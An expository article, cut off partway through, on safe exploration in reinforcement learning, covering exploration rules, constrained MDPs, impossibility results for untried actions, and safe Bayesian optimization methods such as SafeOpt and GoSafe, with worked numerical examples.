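# How a learner can judge which untried actions are dangerous

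## The problem of untried actions that may do lasting harm

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that deals with trial and error when some errors do serious harm. In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner, or agent) takes an action, observes the result, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in future. The method has produced strong players of video games and Go, where a bad move can at worst lose a game. When a learner drives a vehicle or sets a drug dose, some mistakes can cause a catastrophe, meaning harm that no later action can repair.

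Such a learner improves by trying actions whose results it has never seen. Can it tell which ones are dangerous before trying them, from the little it has experienced so far? Researchers have worked on this for well over a decade, but Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits the real-world use of reinforcement learning.

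*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the example of a rover that collects samples on Mars. The rover does not initially know the scientific value of each place or whether the terrain there is safe. If we divide the map into square cells, the rover's state is the cell it occupies. Its actions are to stay or to move one cell up, down, left or right, and its reward is the value of the cell it reaches. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of such an environment. The rover's MDP is simple in that the rover always moves as commanded.

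A rover that always returned to the best rocks it had found so far would miss any better ones behind the next ridge. So it has to explore, which means taking actions to learn what they do rather than because they look best now.

### Two exploration rules with no term for danger

The simplest exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks at random among all the actions. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the rover is moving along the rim of a crater, where one of its five actions leads over the edge. Each step then carries a 2% chance of a random move over the edge, and after 100 steps the chance that the rover has gone over is about 87%. Even a rover with a perfect map would run the same risk, because the random draw does not depend on the estimates.

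*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives a more efficient rule. The algorithm keeps a model of the environment in which every unfamiliar action gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. The learner follows the best plan under that model. Either the plan does well in reality, or it takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, which improves the model. This optimism makes the algorithm good at exploring a map, but it also sends the rover toward an unvisited crater as if the best samples on the planet were there.

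The algorithm can still favor an action after one bad result. It records the reward it received, but keeps the imaginary state in the model until it has tried the action a set number of times. The proof requires that number to exceed the cube of 4NTR/e, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the maximum reward and e the tolerated error. With ten states, a horizon of ten steps and an error of a tenth of R, this is more than 64 billion trials. Practical versions use far fewer, but even one trial is too many if the action wrecks the rover.

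Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledged this limit, pointing out that nobody can expect a learner without prior knowledge to guess the right action in a state where all the others lead somewhere very bad. They considered their results interesting mainly for environments where every state can be reached from every other, a property called ergodicity. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many applications lack this property because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. In a simulation that Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) built on elevation data from Mars for *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, an agent using ordinary exploration promptly got stuck in a crater. Their cautious method covered more ground, which shows that caution does not always reduce coverage.

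Most other exploration methods share this defect. García and Fernández (2015) call them "blind to the risk of actions" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### The tiger and the book

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They also warn that cleverer exploration can be more dangerous than random moves, because a learner may pursue one bad idea coherently over many steps. A rover that plans a trip to the floor of a crater, for instance, is more likely to end up there than one that moves at random nearby.

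"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that, intuitively, it should often be possible to predict which actions are dangerous, even with little information about the environment. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes "only a tiny bit of prior knowledge" to see that the book is safer.

The example is persuasive, but it depends on what the buyer already knows. The buyer has never been bitten by a tiger but knows something about large carnivores and about books. Without that background, the two purchases would look alike. The argument therefore depends on how much prior knowledge a learner needs and in what form. It can be proved that the learner needs some.

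Engineers often supply the knowledge of what is dangerous by hand. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible failures may be too long to write. Even twenty conditions that are each harmless alone form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, any of which might be dangerous. Hand-written rules can also forbid too much. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, find that designers who want to be sure of safety usually set limits so tight that the resulting policies are overly conservative.

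### Putting danger into numbers

To do better than a list, a learner needs a quantity it can estimate for places it has not been. This is usually a safety function f, unknown at the start, and a state s counts as safe if f(s) ≥ h, where h is a threshold. (Where danger also depends on the action, f takes both the state and the action.) For the rover, Murali and colleagues define f as minus the tangent of the ground's slope angle, so flatter ground scores higher. They set the threshold at a slope of 29°, which makes h about −0.55. On their map of a real Martian site, one cell in six is too steep.

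The safe set is the collection of states that the learner currently classifies as safe. It grows as measurements come in, but it has to start from a safe seed, a few states whose safety somebody has established before learning begins, such as the cells around the landing site. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location. Without one, the agent would have to take its first measurement without knowing whether doing so was safe.

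Beyond the seed, the learner faces two sorts of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, so more data can reduce it. The rover does not know how steep the next hillside is, but measurements would tell it. The other sort comes from chance in the environment, which more data cannot reduce. If loose sand makes the wheels slip one time in twenty, a thousand more trials will confirm that rate without lowering it. García and Fernández reproduce an example that shows how much damage chance can do even when the odds are fully known. Leaving aside a small later reward that both share, one policy earns 311 on average but 44 at worst, while another earns 310 both on average and at worst. A learner that maximizes the average would choose the first policy, risking the outcome of 44 to raise its average by one point.

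Epistemic uncertainty matters most for untried actions, and it is usually expressed as a confidence interval. A statistical model (often a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point) supplies a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for each state. The interval runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, and a larger β makes the learner more cautious. Suppose the model predicts f = −0.40 for some cell, with σ = 0.05 and β = 2. The interval is −0.50 to −0.30, which is entirely above the threshold of −0.55, so the rover may enter the cell. If σ were 0.10, the interval would extend down to −0.60 and the rover would have to stay away, even though the best estimate is the same. This method assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate.

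The other common tool is the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. Suppose L is 0.08 per cell and the rover knows that f is at least −0.30 where it stands. Three cells away, f can have dropped by at most 0.24, to −0.54, which is still just safe. Four cells away it might be −0.62, so that cell stays off limits until the rover has measured f somewhere closer to it. The hard part is knowing L, because if the value used is too small, the rover could classify a dangerous cell as safe.

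### Two ways to be wrong

If the learner calls a dangerous action safe, it may take the action and cause an accident, such as tipping over a rover, that ends the learning. If it calls a safe action dangerous, nothing visibly goes wrong, but the rover avoids a valley it could have crossed and brings home fewer samples. This second error does less harm on any single occasion, but it tends to last. As Yang and colleagues stress, a learner can collect data only inside the region it permits itself to enter, so it never makes the direct test that would correct the mistake. Too small a region may prevent accidents, but they add that it is useless in practice because no policy can accomplish a task within it.

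For a given model, a larger multiplier β means fewer accidents but more ground wrongly ruled out. A better method can reduce both errors. On the Martian map, Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with an older one, SNO-MDP, which broke the slope limit once while exploring. Theirs never did, and it also certified more ground as safe, which gave the final policy a mean reward of 0.98 against 0.57. They report 1,979 certified states against 674, but their 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure cannot be a count of distinct cells and the threefold ratio deserves some caution. The comparison also used only one simulated terrain.

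### When and how strictly safety must hold

"Safe" can describe the final learned policy or everything the learner does while learning. A program could crash a thousand simulated rovers while learning to drive very well, and the crashes would do no harm. Yang and colleagues say that safe exploration is unnecessary where a faithful simulator exists. When a learner trains on the real machine, every intermediate policy must be safe too.

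Results that cover only the finished policy can hide harmful mistakes made during learning. *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019, lets researchers measure how well algorithms avoid such mistakes while they learn. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) reports a comparison on a modified version of the suite, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and five million training steps. Two established algorithms, CPO and LAMBDA, met the limit only after roughly 1.5 million steps, which would have been the dangerous ones on a physical robot.

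A limit of that sort belongs to a constrained MDP, which adds a cost function c to the ordinary model. The learner looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over possible runs, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that gives later costs less weight. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. Constrained reinforcement learning suits harms that accumulate and that an operator can tolerate in small amounts, such as wear on the wheels.

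A limit on expected total cost suits catastrophes badly. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected total treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Without discounting, a budget of 25 allows a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every run, and also one that incurs no cost in 39 runs out of 40 and a cost of 1,000 in the other.

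The stricter alternative is to limit every step, so that f(s) ≥ h must hold at all times. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give examples from engineering: the torque in a robot arm, the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, and the altitude of a drone. Exceeding the torque limit even once can ruin the arm, even if the average is low.

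Another option is to cap the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. The cap must apply to the whole run because small risks add up. An independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident at each step becomes about a 63% chance of at least one accident over a thousand steps. Learners that work from noisy measurements can rarely guarantee more than this kind of cap, since a series of unlucky readings can always mislead them. Murali and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form, that the rover stays above the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, and they set δ to 0.05 in their experiments. That 5% covers misleading measurements over the entire run, but not a seed wrongly assumed to be safe or a Lipschitz constant guessed too low.

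## Why past data alone cannot show that an untried action is safe

Somebody has to supply the rover's safe seed and its Lipschitz constant, because no amount of data about other actions can replace them. Two imaginary worlds show why.

### Heaven or Hell

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes a learner whose first action determines every later reward. One action leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. Which action leads to heaven depends on the environment, which the learner does not know. Either choice is therefore catastrophic in some environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

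Hutter's learner has no experience, but experience would not help if all of it came from other actions. Suppose the rover has spent a million steps circling a plain, receiving a reward of 0.5 per step, and has never entered a certain canyon. In the heaven world, the canyon gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the hell world, the rover sinks into dust as it enters and receives no reward from then on. The two worlds are identical on the plain, so every slope reading and reward the rover has collected was equally likely in both. By Bayes' rule, this evidence does not change the odds between them, so if the odds against the hell world were nine to one at landing, they are still nine to one.

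Whatever rule the rover uses to decide when to enter during the next 1,000 steps, it enters after the same number of steps, k, in both worlds, because the data are the same until then. It loses 0.5 for each of the k steps it waits in the heaven world, and 0.5 for each of the 1,000 − k steps after it enters in the hell world. These two losses add up to 500, so at least one is 250 or more. Entering at once loses nothing in heaven and 500 in hell, and never entering does the reverse. Deciding by coin toss only averages the losses of such rules, so it cannot bring both expected losses below 250. A longer run raises the loss in proportion.

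The rover can stay on the plain instead of entering the canyon, but its data cannot show it how to benefit from whatever the canyon holds while staying safe. In Hutter's version, both actions are untried, so the learner cannot avoid taking an untried action.

### An agent that has to try everything

Hutter thought it unfair to blame a learner too much for a single choice made without information. He suggested counting a wrong choice as one error and judging the learner by how well it acts from wherever it ends up. Later work formalized this idea as asymptotic optimality. The standard is lenient: Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in hell meets it, because every action there is equally good.

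In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that meeting even this standard is dangerous. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, discounts later ones, and never gets a reset. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of that gap over time shrink to zero.

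The theorem concerns accessible events. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a particular course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 the event either happens or stops being accessible. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself.

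The proof shows that an agent required to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment can never give up on a course of action. Suppose it gives up after nine tries. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the tenth try and then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so it would behave the same way in both and would never get that reward. To meet the requirement, it must try a tenth time, then an eleventh, and so on without end. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

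One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Anyone who declines to jump also gives up asymptotic optimality, the guarantee of eventually acting as well as possible.

The theorem sets no timescale, so an agent could meet the standard and survive for a very long time. The conclusion is also weaker for weakly optimal agents, since the situations in which they could be destroyed may become ever rarer. More importantly, the result applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. If a designer knows enough to rule out the imaginary heaven, the agent does not need to look for it.

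### How much depends on the prior

An agent can also stop exploring. Hutter's idealized agent AIXI starts with a prior (a probability for every computable environment) and maximizes its expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step after that, and the agent's prior assigns a probability of one half to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at step 1 has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the other. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date never comes. Trying again then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

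The paper treats this as reasonable, and it probably is. But the failed try is equally consistent with a world in which the payments begin tomorrow. The agent gives little weight to that world because of its prior, and a different prior could have kept it trying.

A prior can also make an agent permanently timid. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any chosen policy, such as sitting still. This prior puts about 99% of the probability on a world where any departure from the policy leads to hell, and spreads the rest over all computable environments. While the agent sits still, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the 99% never changes. The agent expects a departure to be worth at most about 0.01, so it keeps sitting still as long as it expects more than that from doing so. This happens even though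 the prior gives every computable environment a nonzero probability.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior. They accept that in fully general environments an agent "cannot guarantee safety on its own".

These are worst-case results, and a learner with a good prior can do better. If nine in ten unexplored canyons are harmless, a rover that assigns each a 10% chance of harm will be right about its risk on average, though it will still be wrecked one time in ten. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a more cautious way to use a prior. It considers a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct. If nine theories imply a 1% probability of harm and a tenth implies 90%, the average is about 10%, which is far too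 low if the tenth is correct. The highest estimate is always a safe upper bound, because the correct theory's estimate is among those compared.

Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues pick the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. They prove that, with enough independent observations from a fixed source, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The result holds if the true theory had a nonzero prior probability and the theories make different predictions about the data. The heaven and hell worlds don't meet the second condition, because they make the same predictions about the plain, so data from the plain will never show which one is real. The cautious rule would still keep the rover out of the canyon, because only the hell world predicts any harm there.

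### Three hundred harmless surprises

An action can be new without being a new kind of action. Suppose the rover makes 300 drives into cells it has never visited, picked at random from a large region, and comes to no harm. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a given side effect. If each case independently carries the same probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

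p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 the limit is 0.99%. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three, which gives 1%. The rover can therefore infer with 95% confidence, without a map or a theory of terrain, that at most about one in a hundred cells in that region is harmful, including the cells it has never entered.

The bound holds only if the next cell comes from the same random draw, and an explorer rarely chooses cells that way. Once it has seen enough flat ground, it heads for the canyon because the canyon is different, and 300 flat cells put no limit on the risk there. The bound also describes the region as a whole, so one particular cell could still be certain to wreck the rover. Even a limit of 1% per drive is too high, since small risks add up over a run. To lower the limit to one in a million by this method alone, the rover would need about three million harmless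 drives.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

Researchers who design safe-exploration methods generally agree that past data alone is not enough. Vignola and colleagues write that a lack of prior knowledge makes safety "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. Their own guarantee requires a rough model whose error has a known bound, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. They also assume that at least one policy keeps the expected cost under the limit, with some margin, in every system within that error bound.

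Other methods start from different assumptions, and most combine several.

| Assumption | What the learner can conclude | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | An action similar to a tested one has a similar result | The limit on how fast danger changes with distance |
| Partial model | An action that is harmless in every version of the model is harmless in reality | The bound on the model's error |
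| Safe seed | It can take its first measurements in certain places without harm | Whoever checked those places |
| Safe prior policy | It can try something new if the cautious policy can still take over afterward | That the policy works from wherever the learner ends up |
| Resets | A bad outcome costs one attempt at most | That the harm really ends with the reset |
| Help | An action that a mentor recommends is about as safe as the mentor's own conduct | The mentor's judgment and availability |

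Unlike the other assumptions, resets give the learner no information about which actions are dangerous. They only let it find out by trying, because it can recover from its mistakes. The usual assumption that every state can be reached from every other has the same effect. A safe seed gives no information about anything outside it until the learner adds a smoothness assumption or a model.

Even access to a mentor and an assumption about similarity may not together be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give their learner a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, and assume that the mentor's advice loses value only gradually as situations become less similar. They prove that a learner that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe if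 it runs long enough.

The paper's proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections, and the right action in each is independent of the right action in the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a learner that can ask the mentor about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the rest, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each mistake carries a risk of no more than one in 20,000, but the learner makes so many that its chance of getting through all million steps safely is roughly one in 77,000. The paper obtains a positive result by also limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

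Another limit of smoothness is that it can settle whether an action is safe only when the action is close enough to something the learner has already tried. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the learner can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that gives at most 1 and is known to be worthwhile in one familiar situation. Suppose that it faces 1,000 rounds, that every situation it meets lies 1,000 units from the familiar one, and that the reward can change by at most 1 per unit. The policy's reward might then still be 1 in every round, or it might be −999. Following the policy once could lose 999, while always abstaining could mean missing out on 1,000 over the whole run. The learner faces the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, even though it knows exactly how smooth its world is.

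## Extending safety from tested actions to similar ones

A learner that cannot judge an action very different from those it has tested may still reach it through a chain of intermediate ones. It tests an action it knows to be safe, uses the result to certify some similar actions as safe, tests one of those, and so on. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), and most later methods of this kind build on it.

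SafeOpt solves a simpler problem than the rover's. Every test starts afresh, so an action affects only its own result, not where the learner ends up. This fits tasks such as choosing a drone controller's settings or an electrode's position. In the original version, f is both the reward and the measure of safety. The learner looks for the action with the highest f and must never test one where f is below h.

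### Predicting the result of an untested action

SafeOpt makes its predictions with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown values of f as random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution. Before any tests, the designer chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the values at two actions. The assumption that similar actions have similar results enters here. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

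k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between actions falls with distance. If ℓ is 1, the correlation is 0.61 between actions one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. Other kernels allow rougher functions.

Similarity can be based on things other than physical distance, such as people's ratings. In one test, Sui and colleagues had SafeOpt recommend movies, using a kernel based on features they had extracted from other viewers' ratings. The safety threshold was the average rating. For one viewer, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the viewer had given the top score, and then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer had rated above the threshold. An algorithm without a safety rule picked a movie below the threshold on its fourth recommendation.

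Suppose the learner has tested n actions and collected the results in a list y, where each result contains random noise with variance s². If the expected value before any tests is zero, the prediction and its variance at an action x are:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the table of kernel values between the tested actions, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each of them, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past results. The variance is k(x, x), its value before any tests, minus a term for how much the tests have reduced uncertainty about x. When x is far from all the tested actions, the entries of k(x) are close to zero, so the prediction returns to nearly zero and the variance to nearly k(x, x), as if the learner had tested nothing.

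A single test is enough to show the effect. Suppose ℓ = 1, s² = 0.01 and the confidence multiplier β is 2, and the learner tests x = 2 and gets a result of 2.

| Distance from the tested action | Prediction μ | Standard deviation σ | Lower bound μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 |

The lower bound meets a threshold of 0 only within about 0.8 units of the test. One unit away, the prediction is still well above 0, but it is too uncertain for the learner to treat the action as safe.

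The results y appear in the formula for the prediction but not in the formula for the variance. The model's uncertainty therefore depends on where the learner has tested, not on what it found there. Even a very surprising result does not increase the uncertainty about neighboring actions unless somebody changes the kernel.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt needs a finite list of actions, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, a threshold h and a safe seed. In each round it does the following:

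1. It computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every action and keeps only the part that overlaps with that action's earlier intervals, so an interval can shrink but never widen. The lower end is l(x) and the upper end is u(x).
2. It certifies an action x′ as safe if some action x that is already in the safe set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two.
3. It lists the possible maximizers, which are the safe actions whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the best lower end of any safe action. All other safe actions are already known to be worse than the best one.
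4. It lists the expanders. A safe action x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified action x′. In other words, the safe set would grow if f at x turned out to be as high as its interval allows.
5. It tests whichever action on the two lists has the widest interval, and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

The algorithm can stop when no interval on either list is wider than a chosen tolerance ε. It then recommends the safe action with the highest lower bound.

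The expanders matter because the actions at the edge of the safe set often give poor rewards. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a rule that always tests the safe action with the highest upper bound. They ran both on 100 random functions, with 100 random seeds each and 100 tests per run. Both methods very rarely tested an unsafe action, but the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped low-reward actions at the edge, even when better actions lay just beyond them. SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value.

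### How growth stalls near a hazard

Suppose the actions are numbers from 1 to 10, the threshold is 0, L is 1 and the seed is action 2. The learner tests the seed and gets a lower bound of 1.5 on f(2). Since f can fall by at most 1 per unit, every action from there up to 3.5 is safe. A test at 3.5 gives a lower bound of 2, which certifies actions up to 5.5. At 5.5 the lower bound is only 0.4, so the safe set grows only to 5.9.

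If each of these intervals is 0.2 wide, the upper ends are 1.7 at action 2, 2.2 at 3.5 and 0.6 at 5.5. Actions 2 and 5.5 can no longer be maximizers, because action 3.5 has a value of at least 2. But 5.5 is still an expander, because if its true value were 0.6, every action from there up to 6.1 would be safe.

Suppose the true value is 0.5 at action 5.5 and keeps falling by 0.5 per unit, reaching the threshold at 6.5. If the learner tests each new edge and always gets a lower bound 0.1 below the true value, the safe set grows to 6.1, then 6.2, then 6.25. It never gets past 6.3, where the true value is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0. Repeated tests near the edge could narrow the intervals and bring the limit closer to 6.5, but not past it.

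If f rises above the threshold again at 7.5 and the best action is 9, SafeOpt will never find it. This follows from the Lipschitz rule. Let z be an action inside the hazard, where f is below h. Between any safe action x and z, f can change by at most L·d(x, z), so f(x) is higher than h by less than that amount. The stretch that x can certify therefore ends before z. A learner with two or more settings to adjust may be able to go around a hazard, but if the hazard completely separates two safe regions, no chain of certified steps will connect them.

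### What the theorem guarantees

Because of such gaps, Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best action in a reachable set and do not promise that it will find the best action overall. They build this set from the seed by assuming that the learner knows f to within ε at every action in the set, adding every action that the Lipschitz rule then certifies, and repeating until no new action qualifies. In the example, with ε = 0.1, the set ends at 6.3.

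The theorem applies if all of these conditions hold:

- Every action in the seed is really safe.
- L is a valid Lipschitz constant for f.
- The square of f's RKHS norm is at most a known number B. This norm measures how complex a function is relative to the chosen kernel, and a function that varies much faster than the kernel suggests has a large one.
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a known size.
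- In round t, the multiplier is β = √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where γ is the most information that t tests could provide about f.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt both tests only safe actions and, after a finite number of tests, recommends an action whose value is within ε of the best in the reachable set. The bound on the number of tests grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

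The multiplier in the theorem is far too large to use. With γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1,150 after 100 rounds, and with intervals that wide the learner could hardly certify anything. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use a later result that allows much narrower intervals:

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here B limits the norm itself, not its square, and s describes the size of the noise. With B = 1, s = 0.1 and the same γ and δ, the multiplier is about 2.5. Both formulas need a value for B, which the learner cannot get from tests. If B is too small, the intervals may not contain the true values. A variant called LoSBO avoids this problem by relying on the Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise instead of B.

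### Safe sets without a Lipschitz constant

Setting the Lipschitz constant too low is dangerous, but if it is too high, the safe set barely grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore leave out the constant and certify any action whose own lower bound from the Gaussian process is above the threshold. They prove that this version is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but they no longer have a proof that it explores the whole reachable set.

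The two rules can disagree. After the single test in the table above, the Gaussian process alone certifies actions up to about 0.8 units away. The lower bound at the tested action is 1.78, so the original rule with L = 1 would certify actions up to 1.78 units away. It certifies more because L = 1 is a much stronger assumption than the kernel. A random function from that Gaussian process is steeper than 1 at about a third of all points, so a designer who trusted the kernel should not have set L to 1.

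The problem of separate regions remains even without the constant. With the usual kernels, predictions become less certain farther from the data, so the learner can still certify as safe only actions near those it has tested.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also separate safety from reward. Their version, SafeOpt-MC, has one function to maximize and any number of safety functions, each with its own confidence intervals. It certifies an action as safe only if every safety function's lower confidence bound is above its threshold.

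### Choosing the most informative test

SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest interval. The learner gains the most information about that action, but not necessarily about the safety of others. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, choose the test expected to reveal the most about whether some other action is safe.

The algorithm uses entropy to measure uncertainty about whether an action is safe. If the Gaussian process gives an action z a probability p of being unsafe, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0.69 when the odds are even and only 0.06 when p is 1%. For each safe action x and each other action z, the algorithm estimates how much testing x would lower the entropy at z, on average over the possible results. It then picks the x with the largest estimated drop at any single z. This requires no Lipschitz constant.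 The full algorithm also estimates how much each test would reveal about the best reward, and runs the test with the highest score on either measure.

On 50 random functions, this method did about as well as SafeOpt. It did better in two harder settings. In the first, f stayed very close to the threshold for a long stretch, and the best reachable action was on the far side. A learner has to measure f very precisely to cross such a stretch. The new method did so, while SafeOpt took longer if its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low. In the second, with four or six parameters to choose, f had two equally good optima, but measurements were noisier on one side than the other. SafeOpt ignores noise when it chooses a test and sampled both sides about equally often. The new method accounts for noise and found good actions in fewer tests.

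Exploring much of the safe set's edge may be unnecessary, because the actions beyond it could not be the best even if they were safe. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) focus on actions that might be both safe and optimal, including actions outside the set certified as safe. Their algorithm tests only certified actions, choosing the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about the actions that might be both safe and optimal. In two artificial problems and a quadcopter tuning task, it matched or outperformed the other safe methods and violated no constraints.

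Hübotter and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any choice of safe tests can reduce the uncertainty about an outside action. They split this uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more tests and an "irreducible" part that would remain even if the learner knew f perfectly at every action it may test. In the single-test example, the standard deviation at action 3, one unit from the tested action, is 0.797. If action 2 were the only one the learner could test, repeating the test a million times would lower it only to 0.795. To learn much more about action 3, the learner has to test an action closer to it.

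### Reaching a separate safe region

GoSafe, an algorithm published by Dominik Baumann and colleagues in 2021, is designed to find safe regions that SafeOpt cannot reach. It monitors the machine during each test, rather than using only the final result as SafeOpt does.

GoSafe begins with a local search much like SafeOpt's. As it searches, it also records the conditions the machine passes through, such as position and speed, along with a controller known to work safely from there. It then tries a controller from outside the safe set. If the machine gets close to leaving the recorded conditions, GoSafe interrupts the test and switches to a backup controller that can take over from that point. If the test finishes without interruption, GoSafe treats the new controller as safe and can continue the local search around it. In the numerical example, GoSafe could try action 9 without first crossing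 the hazard between 6.5 and 7.5.

This works only if harm develops slowly enough for the backup to prevent it. A drone that starts to wobble may give enough warning, but a patient feels an electric shock before anyone can measure its effect. GoSafe also needs reliable measurements of the machine's condition throughout the test, and a backup controller that can recover from every condition on its record.

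### Tests on a drone

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used a version of SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Two adjustable numbers set how strongly the drone reacted to an error in position and to its own speed. In each test the drone had to move one meter to the side, and a computer scored five seconds of flight for accuracy and effort.

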